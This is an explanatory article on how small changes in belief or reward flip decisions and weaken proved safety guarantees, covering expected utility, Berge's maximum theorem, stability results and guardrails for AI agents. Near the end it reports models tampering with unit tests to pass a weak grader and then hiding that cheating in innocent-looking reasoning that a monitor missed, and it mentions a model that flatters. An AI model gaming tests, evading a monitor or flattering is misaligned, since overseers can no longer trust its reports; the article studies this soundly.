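# Discontinuous Decision Rules: How Small Changes in Belief Overturn Choices and Safety Guarantees

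## Beliefs, choices and what it means for a rule to be continuous

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a program) should choose when it does not know what the outcome will be. A decision rule takes the agent's beliefs and goals as input and returns an action. The rule is continuous if small enough changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. It is discontinuous if, for some inputs, an arbitrarily small change can cause a large change in the output. Many standard rules are discontinuous, including the most familiar one, picking the action with the best average outcome. Statisticians have studied the problem formally since at least the 1970s, because nobody knows their own probabilities precisely. The problem also matters to AI safety researchers because several proposed guarantees for AI agents are theorems about agents whose beliefs meet exact conditions.

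### Expected utility, priors, policies and credal sets

In the standard model of belief, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an agent assigns every proposition a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers must obey the laws of probability. When the agent learns some evidence E, it updates by *conditioning*, which makes its new belief in a proposition X equal to p(X and E) divided by p(E). The agent's distribution before it learns the evidence is the *prior*, and its distribution afterwards is the *posterior*. To value an option, the agent multiplies the payoff (the *utility*) in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds the products to get the option's *expected utility*.

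Suppose an agent must decide whether to switch on a system that may or may not be safe. "Proceed" pays 1 if the system is safe and −99 if it is not. "Wait" pays 0 either way. If the agent gives probability p to the system being safe, proceeding has expected utility

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−99) = 100p − 99,

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.99. So an agent that maximises expected utility proceeds above 99% confidence and waits below it.

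A *policy* is a complete plan that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of observations. Suppose the agent can first run a test that every safe system passes and one in ten unsafe systems passes. "Proceed if it passes, otherwise wait" is a policy. It is the best policy for an agent with a prior of 95% that the system is safe, because a pass raises its confidence to about 99.5%. For an agent with a prior of 90%, a pass raises confidence to only 98.9%, and the best policy is to wait whatever the result. The best policy still flips when a test is available, but the flip moves to a prior of about 90.8%.

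An agent that cannot settle on a single probability can represent its belief with a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions, usually convex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee whose members each hold one distribution. If the agent can say only that the system is safe with probability between 98.5% and 99.5%, then the expected utility of proceeding is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the agent needs a further rule to turn that range into a choice. The *maximin rule* picks the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest, which here means waiting. Deciding how to update a credal set on evidence is harder, and different updating rules give different answers.

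### Value, action and accident risk

Now let the confidence of the single-number agent creep up from 98.9% to 99.1%.

| Probability that the system is safe | Best expected utility | Best action | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 0 | wait | 0 |
| 99.0% | 0 | either | between 0 and 1%, depending on how the agent breaks the tie |
| 99.1% | 0.1 | proceed | 0.9% |

The best attainable value has hardly changed, but the action has switched and the accident risk has risen from zero to nearly one in a hundred. As a function of p, the best attainable value is the larger of 0 and 100p − 99, which has a kink at 0.99 but no jump. Over the narrower range from 98.999% to 99.001%, the value changes by only 0.001, while the accident risk still rises from 0 to 0.999%. As the range shrinks further, the change in value approaches zero, but the change in risk approaches one percentage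 point.

The reason is that, at the cutoff, proceeding has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 99, so its expected utility is zero, the same as that of waiting, which gains and loses nothing. A limit on accidents concerns only the chance of loss, which is 1% if the agent proceeds and zero if it waits. Continuity therefore has to be checked separately for the agent's expected utility, its action, and whatever quantity a safety guarantee covers. Continuity in the first does not imply continuity in either of the others.

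Economists and statisticians have made much the same distinction. *Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) calls a preference robust in a given decision problem if the best attainable value changes continuously with the belief. It calls the preference strongly robust if, in addition, nearly optimal choices under the changed beliefs converge to an optimal choice under the original one. In a standard portfolio problem, where an investor splits wealth between a safe and a risky asset, robustness follows from the maximum theorem, a general result on how optima respond to changes in a problem. Strong robustness generally fails unless there is a unique best portfolio. The proceed-or-wait agent has the same problem at exactly 99%, where it has two best actions.

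Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, use a test that is easier to pass. They keep the old decision fixed, change the prior slightly, and measure how far the decision's payoff now falls short of the best available. An agent that keeps waiting after its confidence reaches 99.1% loses 0.1 in payoff, so the problem counts as stable, which is reasonable if only payoff matters.

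A small change in payoffs can also flip the choice, even if beliefs stay the same. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how a language model's best policy depends on its reward, starts from a tie between actions and adds an arbitrarily small bonus to one of them, which makes it the only optimal action. At 99% confidence, raising the payoff for a safe launch from 1 to 1.0001 would make launching the only optimal action.

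### When two beliefs count as close

A "small change in belief" is only defined once we choose how to measure it. The choice of measure hardly matters when there are only two states, since 98.9% is close to 99.1% on any reasonable measure, but it matters a great deal when the agent has beliefs about a continuous quantity such as a position or a temperature.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For the beliefs 98.9% and 99.1% it is 0.002. Gibbs and Su (2002) note in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that some authors define it as twice that figure, so the constants in theorems depend on the definition used. Kara and Yüksel (2018) use the doubled version in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*. They prove that the best attainable expected cost in a one-shot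 problem changes by no more than the largest absolute cost times the distance between the priors. For these two beliefs the bound is 99 × 0.004, or about 0.4, while the actual change is 0.1. The bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the distance does.

*Weak convergence* is less strict than convergence in total variation. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to a limit if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the limit. Shifting all the probability a tiny distance therefore counts as a tiny change. Suppose one person is certain that a rod is exactly 1 metre long and another is certain that it is exactly 1.001 metres. The total variation distance between their beliefs is 1, the maximum, because the event "exactly 1 metre" has probability 1 under one belief and 0 under the other. If the second length approaches the first, the beliefs converge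 weakly, but the total variation distance stays at 1. Gibbs and Su show that the two notions agree when there are finitely many states, since distinct states are then separated by some minimum distance.

One counterexample in Kara and Yüksel illustrates this difference. An agent guesses an unknown number, and its loss is the squared error. Its only evidence is a sensor that reports whether the number is below ½. Suppose the number is either ½ or 1, with equal probability. The sensor gives the same reading in both cases, so the best guess is ¾ and the expected loss is 1/16. If the lower possibility shifts to just below ½, the sensor distinguishes the two cases and the expected loss drops to 0, however small the shift. So in this problem even the best attainable *value* jumps if closeness means weak convergence. This does not contradict the total variation bound above, because the two priors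 are ½ apart in total variation (1 in the doubled version).

Whether a rule is continuous therefore depends on how closeness between beliefs is measured. Weak convergence is the more demanding test, as Stanca notes, because more sequences of beliefs count as convergent and the rule has to be continuous along all of them. It is also often the relevant test, because an agent that builds its prior from many independent samples gets a distribution that converges weakly to the true one, but in general not in total variation.

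The *Hausdorff distance* measures how far apart two credal sets are. It is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Between the ranges 98.5–99.5% and 98.9–99.6%, it is 0.4 percentage points, because the worst-matched point is 98.5% and the nearest point in the other range is 98.9%. If we add a single dissenting estimate that the chance of safety is 50% to the first range, the enlarged set is 48.5 points from the original, however many estimates fall within the original range.

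### Three forms of safety guarantee

A *safety guarantee* here means a proved bound on an agent's behaviour or on the harm it causes, under stated assumptions about its beliefs. How a small error in belief affects the bound depends largely on the bound's form.

Some guarantees bound the agent's own expected loss. If the agent believes the chance of safety is 99.1% when it is actually 98.9%, it proceeds and gets −0.1 on average, where waiting would have given 0. The extra loss from acting on the wrong belief, the *mismatch cost*, is 0.1, and it would shrink along with the error. Regret bounds are guarantees of this kind, where regret is the agent's shortfall against some comparison policy. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a regret bound for a learning agent that hands control to a trusted mentor at random moments and whenever the value it expects falls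 below a threshold. In all but a vanishing fraction of time steps, the agent does about as well as its best mentor or better.

Other guarantees bound the probability of an event. "The chance of an accident is at most 0.5%" is true when the agent is 98.9% confident and false when it is 99.1% confident. "At most 1%" is true at every level of confidence, provided the confidence is accurate, because the agent never proceeds below 99%. So an event bound can hold even when the agent's choice changes abruptly, if its limit is high enough to allow for the resulting jump in risk. It can still fail if the agent's confidence is wrong. An agent that believes 99.1% when the truth is 98.9% runs an accident risk of 1.1%, which is over the limit, with a mismatch cost of only 0.1.

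It therefore matters whose probability a bound refers to. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that training produces a predictor whose use would be dangerous, explicitly measuring danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than the unknown true distribution. In the small example, such a bound would cover the 0.9% but not the 1.1%.

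A guarantee of either kind may also hold only if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. The regret bound of Ebtekar and Cohen assumes that the true environment has positive weight w in the agent's prior, and it contains the term ln(1/w). Halving w adds only ln 2 to that term, but the bound becomes infinite if w is zero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also requires positive prior weight on the true theory for its guardrail, which rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

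Engineering certificates have a similar condition. The certificate in *AI Harness* (2026) adds up the probability that its assumptions fail at each step, over a fixed number of steps. A failure rate of one in a thousand per step gives a bound of 20% over 200 steps, but over 2,000 steps the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The sum excludes any failure mode that the designers left out of the model, however likely it is.

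Learning does not always correct such an omission. In *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a language model with mistaken assumptions about its situation settles on a single value for an unknown quantity. It then gives a flattering answer if the value is above 0.5 and an honest one if it is below. Rewarding honesty more than flattery does not guarantee that the model will settle on a value below 0.5.

### Jumps and steep slopes

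A response can be violent without being discontinuous. Replace the sharp cutoff with a soft one, so that the agent proceeds with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(100p − 99) / 0.01)).

At 98.9% confidence this agent proceeds about once in 22,000 times, and at 99.1% it almost always does. Anyone who can measure its confidence only to the nearest tenth of a percentage point will see the same flip as with the sharp rule. But the soft rule's slope is at most 2,500, so an error of four millionths in p changes the probability of proceeding by at most one percentage point. This gives the engineer an accuracy target, though an extremely tight one, whereas no degree of accuracy is enough at the sharp rule's cutoff.

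*On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* (Cattaneo, 2013) gives an example with both kinds of response. A quantity can be 1, 2 or 3, and the agent's credal set contains every distribution whose mean is at least x. The agent then learns that the quantity is not 2, and conditions each member of the set that gave this a positive probability. If x is 1.99, the lowest mean in the updated set is 1, because one member had put 99% on 2 and 1% on 1. If x is 2.01, every member had put more weight on 3 than on 1, and the lowest updated mean is 2.01. The lowest updated mean is therefore discontinuous at x = 2, where it jumps from 1 to 2.

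For an agent with a single prior, the updated mean changes continuously with the prior, but it can change quickly. If the prior gives the values 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.9%, 98% and 1.1%, and the agent learns that the value is not 2, the updated mean is 2.1. Swapping the two small probabilities moves the prior by a total variation distance of only 0.002, but it lowers the updated mean to 1.9. The mean can change faster when the evidence was less likely beforehand, though the rate stays finite as long as the evidence had some probability.

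The same distinction applies to guarantees, and the 2024 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues has one theorem of each type. In the more general theorem, the guardrail keeps a shortlist of plausible theories and acts on the most pessimistic. A parameter α sets how implausible a theory must be before it drops off the list. The true probability of harm then stays below the shortlist's highest estimate at all times, with probability at least 1 − α/P, where P is the prior weight of the true theory. With α at 0.0001, a prior weight of 1% gives 99% assurance, a weight of 0.1% gives 90%, and a weight of 0.01% gives none. The guarantee therefore weakens continuously but quickly, falling from 99% to nothing as the prior weight drops by less than one percentage point.

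The other theorem covers independent observations from a fixed source. It guarantees that the harm bound will hold from some point on if the true theory has any positive prior weight, but gives no guarantee if the weight is zero. Reducing a weight of one in a billion to zero therefore removes the guarantee, so the guarantee is discontinuous in the prior. How much that matters depends on the amount of data. If a typical observation multiplies the odds on the truth by 1.1, a theory that starts at a billion to one against needs over 200 observations to reach even odds with its rival. After the first hundred, the odds are still roughly 73,000 to one against it, and an agent that had left the theory out would have almost the same posterior.

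## Why the best action can flip while its value barely moves

In the proceed-or-wait example, the best action switches at 99% confidence, while the best attainable value has a kink there but no jump. This pattern is much more general, and the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, underlies it.

### Berge's maximum theorem

The theorem concerns a maximisation problem that depends on a parameter θ. Let F(θ) be the set of available options and f(x, θ) the payoff of option x. In the version that *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) sets out, the conditions are:

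- f is continuous in x and θ together;
- F(θ) is never empty and always compact (for a set of numbers, closed and bounded);
- F(θ) itself changes continuously with θ.

The best payoff v(θ) is then continuous. The set of optimal options is non-empty, compact and *upper hemicontinuous*, which means that any option that is optimal after a small change in θ is close to one that was optimal before. The set need not be *lower hemicontinuous*, so a small change in θ can remove an option from the set and leave no optimal option near it.

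For an agent choosing under uncertainty, θ is its belief, F is a fixed menu of actions and f is expected utility. The value v(p), the highest expected utility available under belief p, changes continuously with the belief. Suppose moving from belief p to belief q changes no action's expected utility by more than δ. The action that was best under p still has an expected utility of at least v(p) − δ under q, so v(q) is at least v(p) − δ. Swapping p and q gives the reverse bound, so the two values differ by at most δ.

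The set of optimal actions behaves differently because it depends on comparisons between actions. If an action is at least as good as every rival at each belief in a converging sequence, it is also at least as good at the limit. An action that is optimal along the sequence therefore stays optimal at the limit, where other actions may become optimal too. But even the slightest change in belief can break a tie. In the proceed-or-wait example, both actions are optimal at the cutoff, but only one remains optimal when the belief moves in either direction.

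The value can also jump if one of the conditions fails. In the earlier sensor problem, the reading changed abruptly at ½, so the expected loss of a fixed guessing policy was not continuous under weak convergence. Compactness fails for an agent that can bet any sum at even odds. At 50% confidence every bet has an expected value of 0, but at 50.1% a larger bet is always better and the attainable value has no upper limit. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) extends the theorem to some unbounded menus by restricting the payoffs instead.

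The condition on F matters for safety because a hard limit on risk makes the menu depend on the belief. Suppose the agent may proceed only if it puts the accident risk at 0.5% or less. At 99.5% confidence it proceeds and expects to gain 0.5, but just below that it has to wait and expects 0. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) states both the full theorem and a weaker form that still applies here. Under the weaker form, the value at the exact limit can be higher than the value just beside it, but not suddenly lower. The risk limit therefore makes the agent switch at a lower accident risk, and its expected payoff now jumps at the switch.

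### Why every useful deterministic rule jumps somewhere

Any deterministic rule for choosing from a finite menu must jump at some belief, unless it picks the same action for every belief.

Suppose d is a continuous rule that assigns one action from a finite menu to each belief. For any two beliefs P and Q, let P_t = (1 − t)P + tQ. As t goes from 0 to 1, P_t moves continuously from P to Q, because the total variation distance between P_s and P_t is |s − t| times the distance between P and Q. Since distinct actions on a finite menu are some minimum distance apart, continuity means that each t has an interval around it on which the action does not change.

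Let t* be the furthest point such that the rule returns d(P) everywhere before it. The action at t* must also be d(P), to match the action just before it. If t* were less than 1, the rule would also return d(P) just beyond t*, contradicting the definition of t*. So t* is 1 and d(Q) = d(P). Since P and Q could be any two beliefs, the rule always returns the same action.

The proof does not use expected utility, so it covers the maximin rule restricted to single distributions, any rule with a safety margin, and any rule of thumb. It assumes that the agent chooses a definite action for each belief from a finite menu, and that the space of beliefs has no gaps. An agent can avoid the discontinuity by randomising or by choosing from a continuous range, such as a range of speeds or dosages. Rounding the agent's confidence to the nearest tenth of a percentage point creates gaps between beliefs, which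 technically satisfies the definition of continuity, but the agent still switches actions between two neighbouring values.

A designer can choose the belief at which the agent switches from one action to another. At the switch, the agent's expected utility changes by the difference between the two actions' expected utilities, which is zero only at a tie. An expected-utility maximiser switches only at ties, so its value does not jump when its action changes. The agent with the 0.5% risk limit switches where proceeding is already worth 0.5, so its value jumps by 0.5.

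Physical machines add a complication because they move continuously. Leslie Lamport's *Buridan's Principle* (1984) considers the old story of an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay. The ass's position after an hour is a continuous function of its starting position, so if it reaches the left bale from some starting points and the right bale from others, there is a range of starting points in between from which it reaches neither. Lamport concludes that no device can make a discrete decision from a continuous input within a bounded time. An agent near a tie may therefore still be undecided at its deadline, and its designer has to make that outcome safe too.

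### The smallest change in belief that flips the choice

A jump is harmless to an agent whose belief is far enough from it, so it helps to know the distance. In operations research, *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* (Isaacs, 1963) derived an expression for how sensitive a choice is to errors in probability. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) re-examined the problem under the same title. They outlined six ways to help a decision maker who is not satisfied with their own probabilities, and developed one in detail, giving an iterative algorithm to find the smallest change in the estimate that would make a different option best.

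With two actions we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the system may also have a minor fault:

| State | Probability | Payoff if proceeding | Payoff if waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.2% | 1 | 0 |
| Minor fault | 0.5% | −9 | 0 |
| Dangerous | 0.3% | −99 | 0 |

Proceeding has expected utility 0.992 − 0.045 − 0.297 = 0.65, so it leads by 0.65. Moving probability from "safe" to "dangerous" reduces that lead by 1 for each percentage point moved, so 0.65 points is enough to reach a tie. Moving it from "safe" to "minor fault" takes 6.5 points. Moving it from "minor fault" to "dangerous" never gets there, since only 0.5 points are available and they remove just 0.45 of the lead. The nearest flip is therefore 0.65 percentage points away in total variation distance. In general the distance between two actions is at least

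lead ÷ (largest payoff difference − smallest payoff difference),

where the payoff differences are taken state by state. It equals this figure if the most favourable state has enough probability to give up.

Because the spread of payoffs is in the denominator, widening it reduces the shift in probability needed to flip the choice, even if the lead stays the same. Suppose the worst payoff becomes −9,999, its probability falls to 0.003%, and the probability of "safe" rises to 99.497% to make up the difference. Proceeding still leads by 0.65, but now a shift of 0.0065 percentage points is enough to flip the choice, and nobody estimates the reliability of a complex system that precisely.

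Pierce and Folks (1969), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, modified the measure to ignore flips that barely affect the payoff. They look for the nearest distribution at which switching would improve the payoff by a fixed amount ε. At any closer distribution, the old decision is within ε of the best. With ε = 0.1, the distance in the first version of the example rises from 0.65 to 0.75 points.

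Pierce and Folks apply this both before and after an experiment, and the two distances can differ greatly. In the earlier two-state example with a test, a prior of 95% is 4.2 points above the level at which the best policy flips. After a pass, the agent's confidence is only half a point above the cutoff. The agent is no more exposed to an error in its prior than before, because an error of 4.2 points in the prior becomes an error of half a point in the posterior. The distance to the nearest flip is informative only alongside an estimate of the likely error in the same probability.

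The mismatch cost also doesn't measure danger. If the true probabilities in the table lie just short of the flip, the chance of an accident is 0.95% instead of 0.3%. Proceeding is still the best action, so the mismatch cost is zero, even though accidents are about three times as likely as the agent believes.

### Rewards and policies in sequential decisions

The standard model for an agent that acts repeatedly is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as one now. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

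Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state).

*The Policy Cliff* applies this model to language models. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word).

Action values depend continuously on rewards. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), because the changes along any path add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the reward can shift action values by up to 0.1. The best action's lead over the second best is called the *action gap*. If the gap is more than 0.2, twice the largest possible shift, the best action stays the same. An optimal policy divides the states into regions that share a best action, and *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) focuses on the boundaries between these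 regions. A small perturbation can change the best action only in states with a small action gap, and in well-behaved problems these states lie near a boundary.

*The Policy Cliff* proves that the optimal policy is continuous at a given reward if every state has a unique optimal action under that reward and all rewards close to it. Because a language model has a finite vocabulary and bounded text length, a small enough change in reward under this condition does not alter the optimal policy at all.

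At a tie the policy is discontinuous. The proof takes a state s₀ where a₁ and a₂ are both optimal and the policy picks a₁, and constructs an arbitrarily small change in reward after which only a₂ is optimal:

1. Start from the optimal action values under the original reward.
2. Raise the value of a₂ in s₀ by ε and leave the other tied actions as they are. If states and actions are continuous, the increase tapers off around that point.
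3. Rearrange the Bellman equation to find the reward that produces the new values. This reward is Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected best value in the next state.

Deriving the reward from action values avoids side effects. A bonus for a₂ alone would make s₀ more valuable, which would raise the value of every action that leads to s₀ and perhaps change choices elsewhere. The constructed reward cancels this by lowering the reward for those actions by up to γε. *The Policy Cliff* bounds the total change in reward by (1 + γ)ε, but the change is at most ε because the two adjustments have opposite signs. As ε goes to zero, the reward converges to the original one, while the policy keeps choosing a₂.

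Picking at random among tied actions does not remove the discontinuity. If the policy gives m tied actions equal probability, the same construction moves all the probability onto one of them. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

Exact ties arise from how designers choose rewards, and would essentially never occur if rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range. Some proposals for AI agents that accept shutdown create a tie on purpose. In language-model training, a common reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so every correct solution gets the same reward. *The Policy Cliff* treats this as the main source of ties. Its own model weakens the point a little, because when the discount factor is below 1, shorter correct solutions are favoured over longer ones and only those of equal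 length tie exactly.

An agent that keeps its old policy after a reward change of ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Similar results exist without discounting. *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations* (2025) shows that in one class of problems, where the agent minimises its long-run average cost, the old optimal policy's cost exceeds the new minimum by at most an amount proportional to ε. The agent could therefore ignore the flip and lose almost nothing.

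Without discounting, the value of a policy can also jump when the policy changes slightly. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) analyses such cases. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for no reward or leave for a one-off reward of 1. If it leaves with probability q at each step, the policy's value is 1 for any q above zero, because the agent eventually leaves, but 0 at q = 0. With γ = 0.99, the value would fall smoothly, from about 0.5 at q = 1% to 0.01 at q = 0.01%. Such jumps occur only where a policy gives some action zero probability, and they do not occur at optimal policies if rewards are never negative.

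The difficulty of learning can be discontinuous too. In *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, Boone (2025) shows that the best achievable regret over T steps grows like K ln T, where the constant K depends discontinuously on the process. For two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 50% and 49%, K is about 50. At 50% and 49.99%, it is about 5,000, because telling the machines apart takes far more trials. If both pay out at 50%, K is 0, since there is nothing to learn. Someone who played the 49.99% machine a million times would lose only 100 payouts on average, so the jump in K describes regret over much longer horizons.

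### From changes in reward to changes in belief

*The Policy Cliff* varies the reward rather than the agent's beliefs. A change in belief has much the same effect if the agent is unsure which reward function is correct, because it then acts on the expected reward, which is the average of R(s, a) over its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the hypotheses disagree by at most r about the reward for any action. A shift in belief of total variation distance δ then changes each expected reward by at most rδ, and each action value by at most rδ/(1 − γ). With r = 100, δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, action values can move by up to 1. This assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward. If it does, its current belief has to be part of the state.

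Errors in an agent's transition probabilities can change action values more than errors in its rewards. If the transition probabilities are off by δ at every step, action values can change by up to γrδ/(1 − γ)², where r is now the spread between the highest and lowest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a transition error of 0.0001 can change action values by about 1, while a reward error of the same size changes them by at most 0.01.

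Changes in belief can break fewer ties than changes in reward, though. A designer can break any tie by adding a bonus to one action, but a change in belief can break a tie only if one action is better under some hypotheses and worse under others. If two wordings of an answer are equally good under every hypothesis, they stay tied whatever probabilities the agent assigns. Proceeding and waiting, by contrast, tie at 99% only because two strong, opposing considerations balance there, so any change in confidence breaks the tie.

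### Do trained language models really jump?

*The Policy Cliff* also reports training experiments that started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. Each of the three classes of prompts (safety, human values and general) had its own reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Model-1 and Model-2 were trained on the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. The paper reports that Model-2 and Model-3 each performed very differently from Model-1 on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training distribution.

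These results are evidence of high sensitivity, but they do not establish a discontinuity. The paper does not quantify the change to the safety reward model, so we cannot tell how large a response would be surprising. Even with that figure, we could not distinguish a jump from a steep slope with only two points on a curve. A proper test would make smaller and smaller changes to the reward and check whether the difference in behaviour shrinks with them or levels off above zero. It would also need several training runs per setting, since the paper attributes variation between runs to noise in sampling and gradient updates. A second training framework gave comparable results, which is somewhat reassuring. The comparison with Model-3 bears less directly on the theorem because it changes the data and not the reward models.

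The training objective also included a penalty, with weight 0.001, for drifting from the initial model. This penalty makes the optimal policy continuous in the reward, as does the entropy bonus, for which the paper proves continuity. But a small change in reward can still change the policy a lot. In a one-step problem with this penalty, a reward bonus b for one of two answers multiplies its odds by exp(b/0.001), so a bonus of 0.005 turns even odds into about 148 to 1.

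The way the training normalised rewards could also produce something closer to a real jump. The training sampled eight answers to each prompt and normalised their rewards within the group, which usually means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If four answers score 1 and four score 1.001, the normalised scores are −1 and +1, just as they would be if the second four had scored 2. If all eight score the same, every normalised score is 0. A tiny difference in reward can therefore affect the update as much as a large one, at least until it is as small as the constant that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

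That would make noise in learned rewards a serious problem, and there is some evidence that it is. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are oversensitive, even though they are good at telling better answers from worse ones. Grouping similar scores into clusters led to better policies. Clustering creates exact ties, and when scores tie exactly, normalisation doesn't push the model in any direction, whereas a near-tie pushes it towards whichever answer the noise favoured. Exact ties can therefore help here, even though the theorems above might seem to count against creating them. The training experiments all used one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one algorithm that normalises rewards within groups, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends.

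*The Policy Cliff* also reinterprets several published failures of language models as consequences of its theory. Most of them are weaker evidence for discontinuity than the paper's own experiments. When a weak grader checked only whether the tests passed, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to tamper with the unit tests for their code, with attempts reaching nearly 80%. They did not learn to do this under a stronger grader that penalised tampering. The two graders reward very different things, so any theory would predict a large difference in behaviour. In another case, reasoning-focused training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. This compares one model before and after training, and the simplest explanation is that the reward left out the constraints.

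The closest thing to a jump comes from a follow-up to the tampering experiment, in which the reward also penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. The model passed more tests honestly than before, but when it cheated, its written reasoning looked innocent and the monitor almost never caught it. This is a change of strategy, not just of degree, as one would expect when a penalty makes one strategy less valuable than another. The paper acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown.

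Its example of a useful tie-break is a sizable penalty used to control the length of a model's reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for each token above or below a target length. A solution that misses the target by 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer.

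## When nearly correct beliefs still produce bad decisions

An agent close to a tie can pick the worse action and lose almost nothing, but only if a small error in belief changes the value of every action only slightly. Otherwise, a policy that is optimal for a nearly correct belief can do much worse than the truly optimal policy, and making the belief even more accurate may not help.

### Stable decision problems

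Kadane and Chuang (1978) formally defined this problem in *Stable Decision Problems*, which first appeared as a 1976 technical report. Their definition uses two sequences of beliefs that both converge weakly to a belief H. One sequence is what the agent believes, and the other is the truth. At each stage, the agent takes a decision whose expected loss, by its own belief, is within ε of the lowest possible. The mismatch loss is the amount by which that decision's expected loss under the truth exceeds the lowest possible under the truth.

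The problem is *strongly stable* if the mismatch cost always vanishes as the beliefs converge and ε then goes to zero, whichever near-optimal decisions the agent takes. It is *weakly stable* if the cost vanishes only for a particular near-optimal decision, which Kadane and Chuang call the stabilising decision. Otherwise it is *unstable*. Their full definition also allows for small errors in the loss function, but they prove that these never affect whether a problem is stable.

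Their main positive result is that a bounded loss is strongly stable with any belief if it is continuous in the unknown quantity, uniformly over decisions. This condition means that a small enough change in the quantity changes the loss of every decision only slightly. Two beliefs that are close enough then give every decision nearly the same expected loss. If each decision's expected losses under the two beliefs differ by at most δ, the agent's mismatch cost is at most 2δ + ε.

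Boundedness alone does not ensure that nearly correct beliefs lead to good decisions. Suppose a crane is safe with loads of up to 10 tonnes, and the agent chooses between proceeding and waiting with the payoffs used earlier. An agent that is certain the load is exactly 10 tonnes proceeds. If the load is really 10.001 tonnes, or even 10.000001 tonnes, the agent loses 99, whereas waiting would have lost nothing.

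Under Kadane and Chuang's criterion, a problem with these payoffs is unstable exactly when the 99% cutoff lies strictly between the probability that the load is below 10 tonnes and the probability that it is at most 10 tonnes. That requires a lump of probability on exactly 10. If the belief is spread smoothly around the limit, the problem is strongly stable. In an intermediate case, the probability of "at most 10" is exactly 99% and part of it sits on 10 itself. Proceeding and waiting then tie, but a small error can only push that lump over the limit, so waiting is the stabilising decision.

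### A small chance of an extreme value

Squared error is the standard loss for estimating a number, and the best estimate under it is the mean of the agent's belief. Kadane and Chuang prove that if the number can be any real number, squared error is unstable for every belief with finite variance.

Stanca presents a version of their counterexample that shifts probability 1/n to the value n². If the agent was originally certain that the number is 0, the new mean is n and the new variance is n³ − n². With n = 10, a 10% chance of the value 100 moves the best estimate from 0 to 10 and raises the variance from 0 to 900. An agent that keeps guessing 0 has an expected loss of 1,000, which is 100 more than if it guessed 10. With n = 100, only 1% of the probability shifts, but the best estimate rises to 100, and an agent that keeps guessing 0 has an expected loss 10,000 higher than if it guessed 100.

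The contamination is small even in total variation, at 1/n. The earlier total variation bound does not help, because it multiplies the distance between beliefs by the largest possible loss, which is infinite here. Stanca gives the wrong sign for the limit of the best expected utility. Utility in the example is minus the squared error, so the best expected utility is minus the variance and falls without bound.

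The 1976 report puts the outlier at n instead of n². For every n, the best estimate then moves from 0 to 1 and the mismatch loss is 1, which is enough to make the problem unstable.

Absolute error is also unbounded, but Kadane and Chuang show that it is strongly stable whenever the expected loss is finite. The best estimate is now the median, which stays at 0 as long as the outlier has less than half the probability, so the agent still chooses the best estimate despite its slightly wrong belief. Its expected loss nevertheless rises from 0 to 10 when n = 10 and keeps growing with n, so an agent can do far worse than it expected even when the problem is stable.

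A slowly growing loss does not guarantee stability either. In another of their examples, the loss from an underestimate equals its size, while the loss from an overestimate is at most 1. If there is actually a 1/n probability that the number is 2n above the agent's guess, keeping the guess adds 2 to the expected loss, while raising it by 2n adds at most 1.

Restricting the number to a bounded range makes squared error strongly stable, but a wide range still allows large losses. On the range from 0 to 100, a 10% contamination can cause a loss of 100, while a 0.1% contamination causes a loss of at most 0.01. Whether utility itself should be bounded is a separate philosophical dispute.

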